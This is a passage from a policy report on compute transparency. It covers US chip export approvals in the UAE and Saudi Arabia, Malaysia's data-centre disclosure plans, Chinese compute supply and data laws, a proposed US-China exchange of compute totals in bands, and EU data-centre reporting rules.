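The agreement also seems to cover only part of G42's computing. In September 2024 the US government approved advanced chips for a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE, with limits on access and use. Microsoft runs its cloud there inside G42's buildings. Chavez concludes that G42 projects using other companies' technology appear to fall outside the agreement, as do some that use Microsoft's technology but are not operated by Microsoft. The same chips in two halls on one site could therefore be subject to quite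 different rules.

### The 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain

During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the plans grew much larger. Under a preliminary agreement, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year, with 100,000 going to G42 and the rest to US companies building there. In Saudi Arabia, Nvidia planned a first delivery of 18,000 GB300 chips, a Blackwell model, to Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The table shows how Chavez described the four main projects in October 2025.

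| Project | Who owns the site | Who runs the computing | Published US oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42, UAE | G42 | Microsoft | Export licence and assurance agreement |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | US companies such as OpenAI and Oracle (expected) | A partnership between the two governments |
| Amazon–Humain, Saudi Arabia | Not disclosed | Amazon | No project-specific arrangement |
| Nvidia–Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain | Humain | No project-specific arrangement |

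The Commerce Department announced the first large approvals for the two Gulf companies themselves in November 2025. G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, about twice Humain's planned first delivery and a third of what G42 hoped to receive each year. The word "equivalent" means the limit is on computing power rather than the number of chips, so a company could buy more chips if it chose older models.

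At 16-bit precision a GB300 can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 per cent of that peak, 35,000 of them running for 90 days would perform:

35,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Either company could therefore pass 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in the September 2024 draft, in about 33 days. A rival government could make this estimate from the public announcement alone, so the announced figure is more useful to it than anything in the Microsoft–G42 agreement. However, the figure is a limit on purchases under one approval and does not show how many chips had arrived or who was using them.

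Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) quotes the administration as saying the licences would carry "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The administration has not published those requirements, and US law generally keeps the details of licence applications confidential. Before the approval, Chavez expected the licences to ban Chinese technology and personnel and to require activity logs, audits and US inspection rights. These are sensible guesses, but outsiders cannot tell whether US inspectors may enter at short notice, what they may look at, or whether they have ever visited.

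### The list of approved companies in the UAE

In July 2026 BIS replaced much of its licensing of AI chip exports to the UAE with a list of recipients that don't need a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allows G42 and its cloud company Core42 to receive advanced AI chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. Eight US companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, can do the same with no expiry date, and so can UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry. Other companies in the UAE can apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary is to decide within 30 days.

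The rule refers to the UAE's own export controls and to a BIS export control officer stationed in the country, who works with local authorities to watch for diversion. It does not require G42 or Core42 to file periodic reports or accept inspections. As written, it is much less demanding than the validated end-user programme. Earlier licences may still impose conditions on chips that G42 received under them.

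The companies also remain subject to US controls on particular uses and users, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains. Since November those controls have included the limit on computing power for Chinese customers, so G42 needs a licence to rent Chinese companies more computing power than the limit allows, even though it may no longer need one to receive chips.

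The list is public, but it gives no quantities and leaves the addresses of G42 and Core42 blank. Security is a reasonable argument for leaving out addresses, since attackers struck two Amazon facilities in the UAE in March 2026, during the war with Iran, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). Publishing the country's total computing power could reassure foreign governments more than publishing each building's address.

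Foreign governments may also doubt that the companies earned their places through good security. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that the decision followed UAE airstrikes on Iran and direct lobbying of the White House. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser. In January 2025 he and others agreed to buy 49 per cent of a Trump family cryptocurrency company. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, says the new status will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He may be right, but a government in Tehran or Beijing would see chips going to a military partner, with no published evidence of how it uses them.

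### Malaysia's exit permits

Malaysia instead began by controlling chips that leave the country. Since July 2025, anyone who exports US-made high-performance AI chips from Malaysia, or moves them through it, has needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The trade ministry's announcement also cited the act's requirement that companies notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping an unlisted item they know or suspect will be misused. Exporters and carriers report to the Malaysian government, which did not promise to publish the permits or share them with the US government.

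Malaysia's export permits provide no information about chips that stay in the country. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, and its regulations have not required data centres to name their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Industry sources told the paper that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. If that is right, the permits leave out most of the information the US government wants, because a Chinese company can rent chips in Johor without exporting them.

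The Speedmatrix case showed the limits of these rules. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that if the company had bought its chips for its own use in data centres, there was no obvious law for investigating it, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix is a tenant, but the ministry said these visits were regular monitoring and had not cleared the company. By 24 November the ministry was verifying the case with other agencies.

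### The planned disclosure law

Johari also announced that Malaysia would legally require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The government wants to know each site's location, its operator and the large cloud companies behind it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Fifty-five of the 117 approved projects were operating. The Digital Ministry expects to put a bill before parliament in 2027, so the details may change.

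The data centres would report to the Malaysian government. Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026) reports Johari saying that the United States could always check with the government, which could tell it where the data centres using the chips were. The minister did not announce any plan to publish the reports or give China the same information.

On 24 November Johari narrowed the plan to chips under US export control. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) quotes the minister as saying it "will not cover other GPUs". A data centre full of Chinese AI chips would therefore declare none of them. The narrower scope makes sense if Malaysia mainly wants to keep its access to US chips, but the totals would not show how much training compute the country hosts, only how many chips under US export control it has.

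The ministry also admitted that operators had given it no details about their customers in China, and said it would collect customer information continuously under the new rules. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found the lack of details understandable because most operators have promised their clients confidentiality. A landlord that rents out only space and power may not know who the final users are. Tan wants a confidential channel for reports, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). That would make companies more willing to report, but it would not inform foreign governments unless Malaysia also published totals.

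The electricity figures would provide a rough check on the chip counts. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that the H100 is rated at 700 watts and the newer B200 at 1,000. Leaving aside power for cooling and other equipment, seven megawatts could therefore run 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s. The B200s would have about 60 per cent more computing power by the US measure. Chips also often draw less than their rating, and may spend months in storage before being installed. A power reading could expose a data centre that had sold nearly all of its chips, but probably not one that had sold a tenth. To detect the smaller sale, officials would need the chips' models and serial numbers, and would have to inspect the site. Johari did not say whether the law would require either.

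Even crude national totals can be useful. A deputy minister told parliament that Malaysian data centres were using 603 megawatts in June 2025, less than half of the 1,276 megawatts they had declared as their maximum demand, according to w.media's *Data centers in Malaysia consume 50% of declared demand; risks stranded assets* (2025). That power could have run at most about 861,000 H100s at their rated wattage, even if nothing else in the buildings had used electricity. The real number was certainly far lower, since many data centres do ordinary cloud work. The declared maximum would have given a ceiling more than twice as high, so a foreign analyst who relied on it would have badly overestimated how much computing hardware the country was running.

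Malaysia also wants information in return. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports that Johari asked Washington to tell Malaysia which companies intend to bring chips into the country. He later urged Nvidia to be open about its buyers. BIS could supply much of this information from the delivery reports and licence applications it now receives. Cooperation has been poor so far. Singapore's authorities said in November that they had "received limited information or assistance" from the United States in their 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies.

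### Getting into a building in another country

A US official needs the host state's permission to enter a data centre in Johor or Abu Dhabi and demand its records, because states may not enforce their laws on another state's territory without its consent. In practice, the official also needs the operator's cooperation. The validated end-user programme tried to secure both before any chips were delivered. The November 2026 rule relies instead on the records that sellers collect from data centres. If a data centre refuses to provide them, the US government can stop further deliveries but can't go in and count the chips already there.

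Malaysian officials are natural inspectors because they can inspect a site under their own law, without asking the United States. But Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, so its government may be reluctant to look for reasons to close a site. Joint visits would help, with Malaysian officials providing the right of entry and US officials checking serial numbers.

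### Conflicting duties and confidential records

Even a willing operator may be unable to disclose everything. Suppose a UAE cloud provider has agreed by contract to keep a bank's name secret, and BIS asks for a list of customers. The provider can break the contract, leave the bank off the list, or stop buying US chips. The validated end-user programme excused applicants from naming customers if the law forbade it. This respected the host's law but removed the most useful part of the disclosure in the countries with the strictest secrecy laws. The November rule instead counts any non-disclosure against the data centre, whatever the reason.

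Chinese customers pose a particular difficulty, partly because China limits what information companies may give foreign authorities. The law firm Morgan Lewis warns that these customers may be unable to sign a contract acknowledging that US export controls apply to them. It suggests a clause in which each side agrees to share accurate information that the other needs to meet its own legal duties, without endorsing any country's law. Chinese customers might sign such a contract, but a Chinese regulator could still object when someone asked for the information.

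Privacy law is probably a smaller obstacle when the customers are companies, but staff records are more sensitive. The validated end-user programme could require a data centre to bar people working for countries of concern, and the expected Gulf licences would ban Chinese personnel. To show compliance, an operator might have to give a foreign government its employees' names, nationalities and login records. Inspectors could instead read those records on site and report only whether the operator complied. The company could still send its chip totals abroad as usual.

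### US law and American clouds abroad

The US government has more power when the operator is American. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US investigators with a valid order can require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is on a server abroad. They could serve an order on Microsoft in the United States for records kept in Abu Dhabi. The law is for criminal investigations and does not require providers to report routinely on compute. Complying with an order can also put a provider in breach of the host country's law, and the Act's formal procedure for resolving such conflicts covers only countries that have an agreement with the United States.

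In Malaysia and four other countries, BIS accepts a delivery report in place of a licence when the recipient is American-owned, partly because it can pursue the company in the United States. That legal authority also worries foreign customers. A Malaysian ministry that rents computing from Amazon in Kuala Lumpur uses a local data centre, but its provider also has to obey US courts.

Brackett (2025), in *Cloudbusting*, argues that governments deciding whether to trust a cloud provider should use criteria that verifiably improve security, rather than start with where its servers are. This is a good argument for protection against hackers. It is less helpful to a government that wants to know who can compel the provider to disclose information, because that depends on where the servers, the company's headquarters and its ultimate parent are located.

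### Sovereignty and consent

Critics can object that these arrangements turn host states into branch offices of a US agency. The clearest example is G42, which must become a US company or win fresh approval from BIS to keep its access to chips after 6 April 2027. The rule does not define a US company. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) lists possibilities including incorporating in a US state, selling a majority stake, and placing sensitive operations under a separate American board. Export control specialists told the outlet that they had never seen such a clause. According to sources in the Hindustan Times article, UAE officials had indicated that G42 would become mostly US-owned. A sale would strengthen US access to G42's records, but the UAE would lose its best evidence that a country outside the United States and China can compete at the frontier of AI.

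The usual reply is that nobody forces these countries to buy American chips. Johari, for example, told Malaysian journalists that anyone willing to comply can buy them. The UAE lobbied two administrations for access and offered investment and military support in return. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that he sees the Gulf's place in the American computing network as a way to gain more autonomy over time.

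The reply is more convincing for the UAE than for Malaysia. The UAE negotiated, knew that its approval would expire, and gained privileges that most countries lack. Malaysian data centres bought many of their chips before the November rule, which then changed the terms for data centres already serving large Chinese customers. When the rule took effect, Johari was still asking Washington what it meant. Consent also means less when buyers have no good alternative. EnterpriseAM reports that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and that chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same US approvals.

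A host could make the bargain more equal by asking for information as well as chips. Malaysia, for example, could agree to joint inspections only if BIS shared its delivery records. It could also publish the national total of chips, so that Washington and Beijing received the same figure from the only government with a right to enter every building. But Beijing would have little reason to trust a total that Malaysian officials had checked only with Americans, and Washington would want the count to include Chinese-made chips.

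## Chinese compute suppliers and reciprocal disclosure

American export records can show how many Nvidia chips went to Malaysia, but not how many chips Huawei makes in China. Only Chinese companies and the Chinese government can supply that number. So far the US government has sought information about Chinese computing by attaching conditions to American hardware, which gives Beijing no reason to volunteer information about its own hardware.

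### The suppliers and their chips

Huawei designs the Ascend AI chips, builds servers around them and rents out computing through its cloud. Alibaba and Tencent run large clouds and train models, such as Alibaba's Qwen. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, needs AI chips for its own products and also has a cloud business. The state-controlled companies China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom run data centres as well as telephone networks.

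Chinese-made chips held 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to market data cited by Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher who testified to a US House committee. Huawei accounted for about half of those sales. Before 2023, Nvidia held at least 90 per cent of the market. Chan reports that Huawei is expected to produce 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and that Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, plans to deliver 500,000 of its own chips that year.

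Huawei gives the 950PR's peak speed as about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That is a TPP of 8,000, half that of Nvidia's H100, so 750,000 of these chips would equal about 380,000 H100s. Chinese factories may miss the target because they cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Chan says the older machines they use instead produce fewer working chips at a higher cost.

The rest of China's compute comes from foreign chips. The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, lists four routes:

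- sales that Washington licenses, including Nvidia's H200
- smuggling
- chips that foundries such as TSMC and Samsung make for possible Chinese front companies in other countries
- rental through cloud services

The White House says the Chinese developer Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia GB300s it rented in Thailand. A count of chips in China would have missed that cluster.

The Institute estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China and produces 50 to 100 times as much. If both estimates are right, and American companies use roughly what US chip designers produce, Chinese-made chips supply 10 to 20 per cent of the compute available to Chinese companies. This is compatible with Chinese-made chips' 41 per cent market share, because that figure covers one year's sales inside China and excludes rented capacity.

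The tenfold estimate is hard to assess because the Institute attributes it to forthcoming work and gives no margin of error. Smuggled chips and chips rented through foreign subsidiaries are also the easiest to miscount. An error of a factor of two in either direction would not be surprising. Planned spending is at least consistent with a large gap. Chan notes that Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

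### What Beijing collects and publishes

The Chinese government can probably count the chips in its country more easily than the US government can. Since 2022, a national programme called East Data, West Computing has steered new data centres towards eight hub regions, several of them inland. A 2025 plan from the industry ministry aims to link data centres into a network where users can find and rent spare capacity, which requires operators to describe their computing resources in a common format. The state is also the telecom companies' controlling shareholder and can ask them directly for this information. Since November 2025, companies have had to report cybersecurity incidents to regulators in real time, according to Cory (2026), a trade consultant who testified to a US congressional commission.

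Officials may know less about smuggled chips and clusters that Chinese companies rent abroad through subsidiaries. Companies have good reasons to keep both secret, even at home.

China also publishes national totals for AI computing power, which the United States does not. The official total was about 90 EFLOPS (1 EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second) at the end of 2024 and nearly 800 by the middle of 2025. Most of the increase probably comes from counting 16-bit operations instead of 32-bit ones, since AI chips perform many more 16-bit operations per second. A foreign analyst who missed this could conclude that China had expanded its capacity ninefold in six months. At 16-bit precision, 800 EFLOPS is equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. The totals do not show which companies hold the chips or how many are foreign.

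### What a Chinese supplier may tell foreigners

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the approval of the Chinese authorities. The article applies to data of any kind, including a count of servers. BIS enforces export controls, so Alibaba would be taking a serious risk if it answered BIS's questions about a data centre near Beijing without that approval.

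Other rules apply when the recipient is a foreign researcher or business partner. A company must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China before exporting "important data". Cory points out that the national definition is imprecise enough for regulators to classify commercial data as important after the fact. Rules from March 2024 require companies to identify such data themselves, but exempt them from applying for an assessment unless a regulator has notified them. Alibaba's lawyers could not be sure whether a chip count is important data. The most serious violations of the Cybersecurity Law can now bring a fine of 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) and the loss of a business licence, so most companies would choose to disclose nothing.

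China's state-secrets law, revised in 2024, covers economic and scientific matters as well as military ones. It also protects "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but would harm a government body's work if released. A telecom company that hosts a ministry's servers would have to consider both categories before describing the site to anyone.

None of these laws prevents the Chinese government from disclosing a total itself. The practical way to run an exchange is therefore for suppliers to report to the government, which would then pass on a total without naming any company.

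### The complaint about one-way transparency

Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), by Yao Xu and Li Chenyao, sets out a Chinese objection to the draft US rule on chip exports that the administration withdrew in March 2026. According to press reports of the draft, a company that wanted more than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have needed US approval before seeking an export licence. Yao and Li expected the review to cover the data centre's purpose, its business model, the customers renting its capacity and the architecture of the models. US officials might also have claimed a right to enter the building and read its operating logs.

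Yao and Li argue that an operator who refuses to name its customers probably won't get the chips, while one who names them gives up commercial secrets and may lose the customers' trust. The US government meanwhile discloses nothing comparable about American data centres. Yao and Li call this "a largely one-way transparency requirement" and warn that data centres outside the US would come to resemble US enclaves. Their example is Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with capacity from 200,000 GB300s in Europe.

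The American reply is that a seller is entitled to know where dangerous goods end up, so disclosure is a condition of purchase. Chan told the committee that US technology must not support China's military capabilities. A cluster can change users without moving, so the name on the original order is not enough to rule out a military user. The Institute for Progress adds that Washington has done too little to stop smuggling.

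The reply justifies asking who uses the chips and where they are, but it is a much weaker reason to ask about a model's architecture, which reveals little about smuggling. Washington's concerns also go beyond military use. Chan also wants the controls to preserve an American edge in frontier models, and the Institute recommends tighter controls partly because a larger lead would give the United States more leverage in negotiations. Chinese officials who read such testimony have reason to think that anything they disclose will help Washington decide what to restrict next.

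However, Yao and Li's complaint also describes China's own system quite well. Both governments care more about seeing into foreign computing than about letting others see into theirs. Cory argues that Chinese law restricts what data leaves the country while giving the state broad access to data that Chinese companies hold anywhere in the world, with "no equivalent reciprocal obligation". A Malaysian bank that uses Alibaba's cloud could not learn from any public record whether Chinese officials had asked for its data.

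### When it pays to reveal a stock of chips

A government with less compute than its rival may prefer to keep the amount secret. If China disclosed an honest figure, Washington would learn how well the export controls work. A low figure would weaken Beijing's position in trade talks, and one higher than Washington expected could prompt new restrictions.

Another problem is that a rival can estimate undeclared hardware by subtracting the hardware it already knows about from a total. The following figures are invented, but the proportion of Chinese-made chips fits the Institute's estimates.

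| Source of compute | Amount, in H100 equivalents | What Washington knows |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made in China | 150,000 | An estimate of 100,000 to 200,000 |
| Legal imports | 350,000 | The exact figure, from sales records |
| Smuggled chips | 100,000 | Very little |
| Capacity rented abroad | 400,000 | Part of it, from data centres and sellers |

The first three rows cover chips in China and total 600,000. If Beijing declared that number, US analysts could subtract legal imports and their estimate of domestic production, and conclude that smugglers had brought in the remaining 50,000 to 150,000. The declaration would therefore confirm the smuggling and give Washington a reason to investigate particular sellers, and the companies using those chips might lose their supply.

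Concealment can also hurt the country that practices it. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles, and many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By September 1961 US intelligence, using satellite photographs, had cut its estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The United States was already building up its own force, which later included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union gained some prestige from the exaggeration but then faced a much larger US arsenal.

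China could be in a similar position if US officials overestimated its compute. If they believed it had half as much as the United States when it really had a tenth, they might speed up military AI projects or cut safety testing to stay ahead. A credible Chinese figure would give them less reason to do so. US officials could also underestimate China's compute. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. As long as American leaders hold that view, Beijing has little exaggeration to correct and may be content to let them underestimate it.

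### The official dialogue and the expert talks

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it. Later that month the countries' leaders agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical apart from their names for AI.

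The planned agenda concerns how AI behaves and how people use it. According to *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* in The Straits Times, Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command. The same article quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, asking what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end of the channel. In *Caixin*, Abiri (2026) proposes that the talks next cover what developers must do before releasing a system.

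Chips have remained a separate dispute. BIS announced its rule on remote access three days before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned AI chips. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

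United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue would be on 27 November. Neither government appears to have announced any result from it, or to have put computing capacity on the agenda. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested in May that leaving chip exports to other meetings might improve the atmosphere, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Keeping chip exports separate may well have helped the dialogue to start, but it also makes compute awkward to raise, because asking how many chips China has sounds like part of the export dispute.

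Scientists have gone further in unofficial talks. At an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers called on governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. Each government would keep its own register, so Beijing and Washington could exchange the information but would not have to. The Institute for Progress now wants the official dialogue to discuss which verification technologies the two countries would use, and whether they or a third party would carry out the checks.

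### Exchanging national totals in bands

A first exchange could be very small. Twice a year, each government would tell the other which band contains the combined TPP of the AI chips installed on its territory. Each band would be twice as wide as the one below it, so a band of 5 to 10 billion TPP would be followed by one of 10 to 20 billion. The two sides would agree beforehand on which chips to count.

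In the invented example, the 600,000 H100 equivalents in China come to 9.5 billion TPP, so China would declare the lowest of these bands. If the United States had 8 million H100 equivalents at home, or about 127 billion TPP, it would declare the band from 80 to 160 billion. Each side would learn that the American stock was 8 to 32 times the size of the Chinese one.

The upper limit of the Chinese band is equivalent to about 632,000 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their peak, that many chips could perform at most 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. This would cap any single training run in China over that period, but not a run in Thailand.

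The band also makes the subtraction much less revealing. US analysts could infer only that between zero and about 180,000 chips had been smuggled, so the declaration would not prove that any had been. Beijing would also reveal little about how far behind it is, because American researchers already publish a ratio within the range that the bands imply.

The first exchange should exclude capacity rented abroad, because the November rule gives Chinese companies a reason to hide it from both Beijing and Washington. Host countries could publish their own totals instead. US officials would find this unsatisfying, since the Chinese clusters that worry them most may be in those countries. A declaration covering those clusters would probably require a promise not to use it for enforcement, which Congress would be unlikely to accept at present.

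The US government might find it harder than China's to produce its own figure. It never adopted the 2024 plan to make companies report their large clusters, and BIS's delivery reports cover chips going abroad. Officials could estimate a total from the sales records of Nvidia and other chip designers, but Google would have to report its own chips separately. Beijing is unlikely to replace its published totals with a more useful figure unless it gets one of similar quality in return. In November its commerce ministry asked for trade relations based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*. For compute, that would at least require Washington to count American companies' capacity as thoroughly as it wants Beijing to count Chinese companies' capacity.

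Neither side could verify the other's band from the declaration alone. The Institute for Progress wants US intelligence agencies to track foreign compute with satellite images, infrared sensing and supply-chain records. These methods could expose a figure that was wrong by a factor of four, but probably not one that was off by 10 per cent. Small errors matter mainly near the edge of a band. If China's stock grew by 6 per cent from 600,000 H100 equivalents, it would move into the next band, and a careless reader in Washington might think the stock had doubled.

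The governments could start by explaining how they count computing capacity. Chinese officials could state which chips and number formats their published totals are based on, and American officials could explain how TPP treats the same hardware. Companies would not have to provide any new data. These explanations would fit a dialogue about testing methods more easily than a demand for chip counts, and would prevent mistakes like reading a change of number format as a ninefold expansion.

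## European data-centre reports and US company filings

Some compute suppliers already have to disclose information for reasons unrelated to AI. The European Union collects figures from data centres because it wants them to use less energy and water, and US securities law requires listed companies to explain their finances to investors. Neither duty was designed to calm fears between states, but both show how suppliers respond when they are legally required to disclose facts they would prefer to keep private.

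### What European data centres report

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out what data centres must report under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, which was revised in 2023. It applies to any site whose computing equipment has a rated demand of at least 500 kW. About 700 H100s would reach that level on their own, which happens to be close to the 758 H100s in the US remote-access rule.

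By 15 May each year, the operator sends figures for the previous calendar year to a European database, directly or through a national one. They include:

- the site's name, owner, operator and municipality
- the rated power demand of its computing equipment
- the energy used by the whole site, and by the computing equipment alone
- water use, reused heat and renewable energy
- the capacity of its servers and storage
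- data traffic in and out

Operators calculate server capacity from a server benchmark and may estimate it from the part numbers of their central processors, so it isn't a direct measure of AI compute. The reports have no field for the number of AI chips at a site. The power figures are more useful because a site's power limits how many chips it could run. But they don't show when the chips ran. A cluster that runs at full capacity for three months and then sits idle for the rest of the year uses about as much energy as one that runs at a quarter of its capacity all year.

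The amount of detail available depends on who is asking.

| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
| European Commission | Every figure for every reporting site |
| A member state's government | Every figure for sites on its own territory |
| The public, including foreign governments | National and EU totals for the number of sites, power demand, energy and water, plus average efficiency |

A French official therefore can't look up a German data centre. But the directive also requires member states to make operators publish much of the site data, except for trade secrets. EUDCA, the European data-centre industry association, advises its members that what becomes public depends on how each country has written the directive into national law.

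### Missing sites and doubtful totals

In the first reporting round, 770 data centres submitted figures, about 35 per cent of an estimated 2,199 in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which consultants prepared. Of the 770, 335 were in Germany. In Ireland, a major data-centre hub, 18 of an estimated 123 sites reported. The results include no sites from six countries.

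The 35 per cent is a rough guide to compliance, because both numbers behind it include sites below 500 kW, most of which had no duty to report. The reporting sites used about 14 terawatt-hours of electricity, while the Greek outlet InfoCom cites an International Energy Agency figure of 68 terawatt-hours for all EU data centres in 2024. The years don't match exactly, but the sites that did not report probably use most of the electricity.

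Some of the published totals also look wrong. The six Greek sites had a combined rated demand of 1.78 MW, yet they used 36.9 gigawatt-hours in a year, an average of 4.2 MW. Cooling can't explain the gap, because the reported Greek efficiency figure implies that the computers alone drew about 2.6 MW. Perhaps one operator left out its rated demand. The consultants also give an average rated demand of 17 MW per site. For 770 sites, that would total 13 GW, three and a half times the EU total of 3.7 GW in the same document.

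### How site data became confidential

In its first draft, in December 2023, the Commission said it would publish the data in aggregated form. In the consultation that followed, Microsoft and the lobby group DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed the same new article, which classified all data on individual sites as confidential. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, found that the Commission adopted the article almost word for word. The article also blocks requests under the EU's laws on access to documents and environmental information. In early 2025 a senior Commission official reminded national authorities that they had to keep the site data secret.

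Microsoft's submission, quoted in Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, argued mainly that competitors could use electricity and traffic figures to see which markets were growing and where to invest, and that attackers could use a site's bandwidth to work out how much traffic would overwhelm it. DIGITALEUROPE (2024) was also concerned about buildings where tenants install their own servers, because it was unclear whether tenants could share data with the landlord and how secure that data would be.

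The bandwidth argument is persuasive, but it doesn't justify hiding a site's annual water use. The argument about competitors identifies a real harm to Microsoft, although Microsoft's customers might benefit if rivals built capacity where demand was highest.

Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules, particularly the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam wants authorities to decide case by case what deserves protection. The barristers at Landmark Chambers cite an EU court ruling that requires this. They add that the Commission relied on commercial confidentiality and did not invoke the convention's exception for public security, even though Microsoft had raised security. In the Commission's favour, they note that it received more than a hundred submissions and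 rejected other changes that Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE wanted.

Alex de Vries-Gao, who studies the environmental footprint of AI at VU Amsterdam, said the industry had a real interest in hiding the numbers. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* calls the clause "essentially plagiarized" from lobbying documents. *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026) reports that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to drop the clause in May 2026.

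The Commission says confidentiality was always part of its proposal. Schmidt and Joyner's sources say officials also feared that operators would stop reporting if their figures became public. The fear is reasonable, but confidentiality has not produced much reporting either. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, says many of them withheld some or all of their data as business confidential, even though it was going into a confidential database. A promise of confidentiality may be necessary to get suppliers to cooperate, but it was not enough here, and operators would also need to expect consequences for not reporting.

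### The 2026 revision

In September 2026 the Commission adopted a second regulation, and the Parliament and member states had two months to object. From August 2027, each reporting site will get a public label. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) explains that the label grades two ratios from A to G: the site's total energy use divided by its computers' energy use, and its water use per unit of computing energy. Everything not on the label stays confidential, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026).

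A ratio can make an estimate of a site's size more precise, though it does not show the size by itself. Suppose local planning documents show that a data centre draws 100 MW on average, and the site has the top energy grade. Its ratio is then at most 1.15, so at least 87 MW reaches the computers. Without the grade, an analyst would have to guess how much power went on cooling.

The authorities will learn less in other respects. The revision drops the traffic figures, and DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026) reports that the draft further relaxed the duties of landlords who struggle to get data from tenants. This matters for training compute because neoclouds often house their chips in other companies' buildings. Nobody systematically audits the figures yet. The Commission must review the scheme by the end of 2028, and Linklaters lists partial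 auditing among the options.

### What the AI Act asks of developers

The EU's AI Act requires model developers, rather than compute suppliers, to provide information about training compute. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document how it trained the model, including the compute used, the training time and the energy consumed. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will.

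Since August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has been able to demand the documentation and any further information it needs to judge whether the developer complies. It can also evaluate the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

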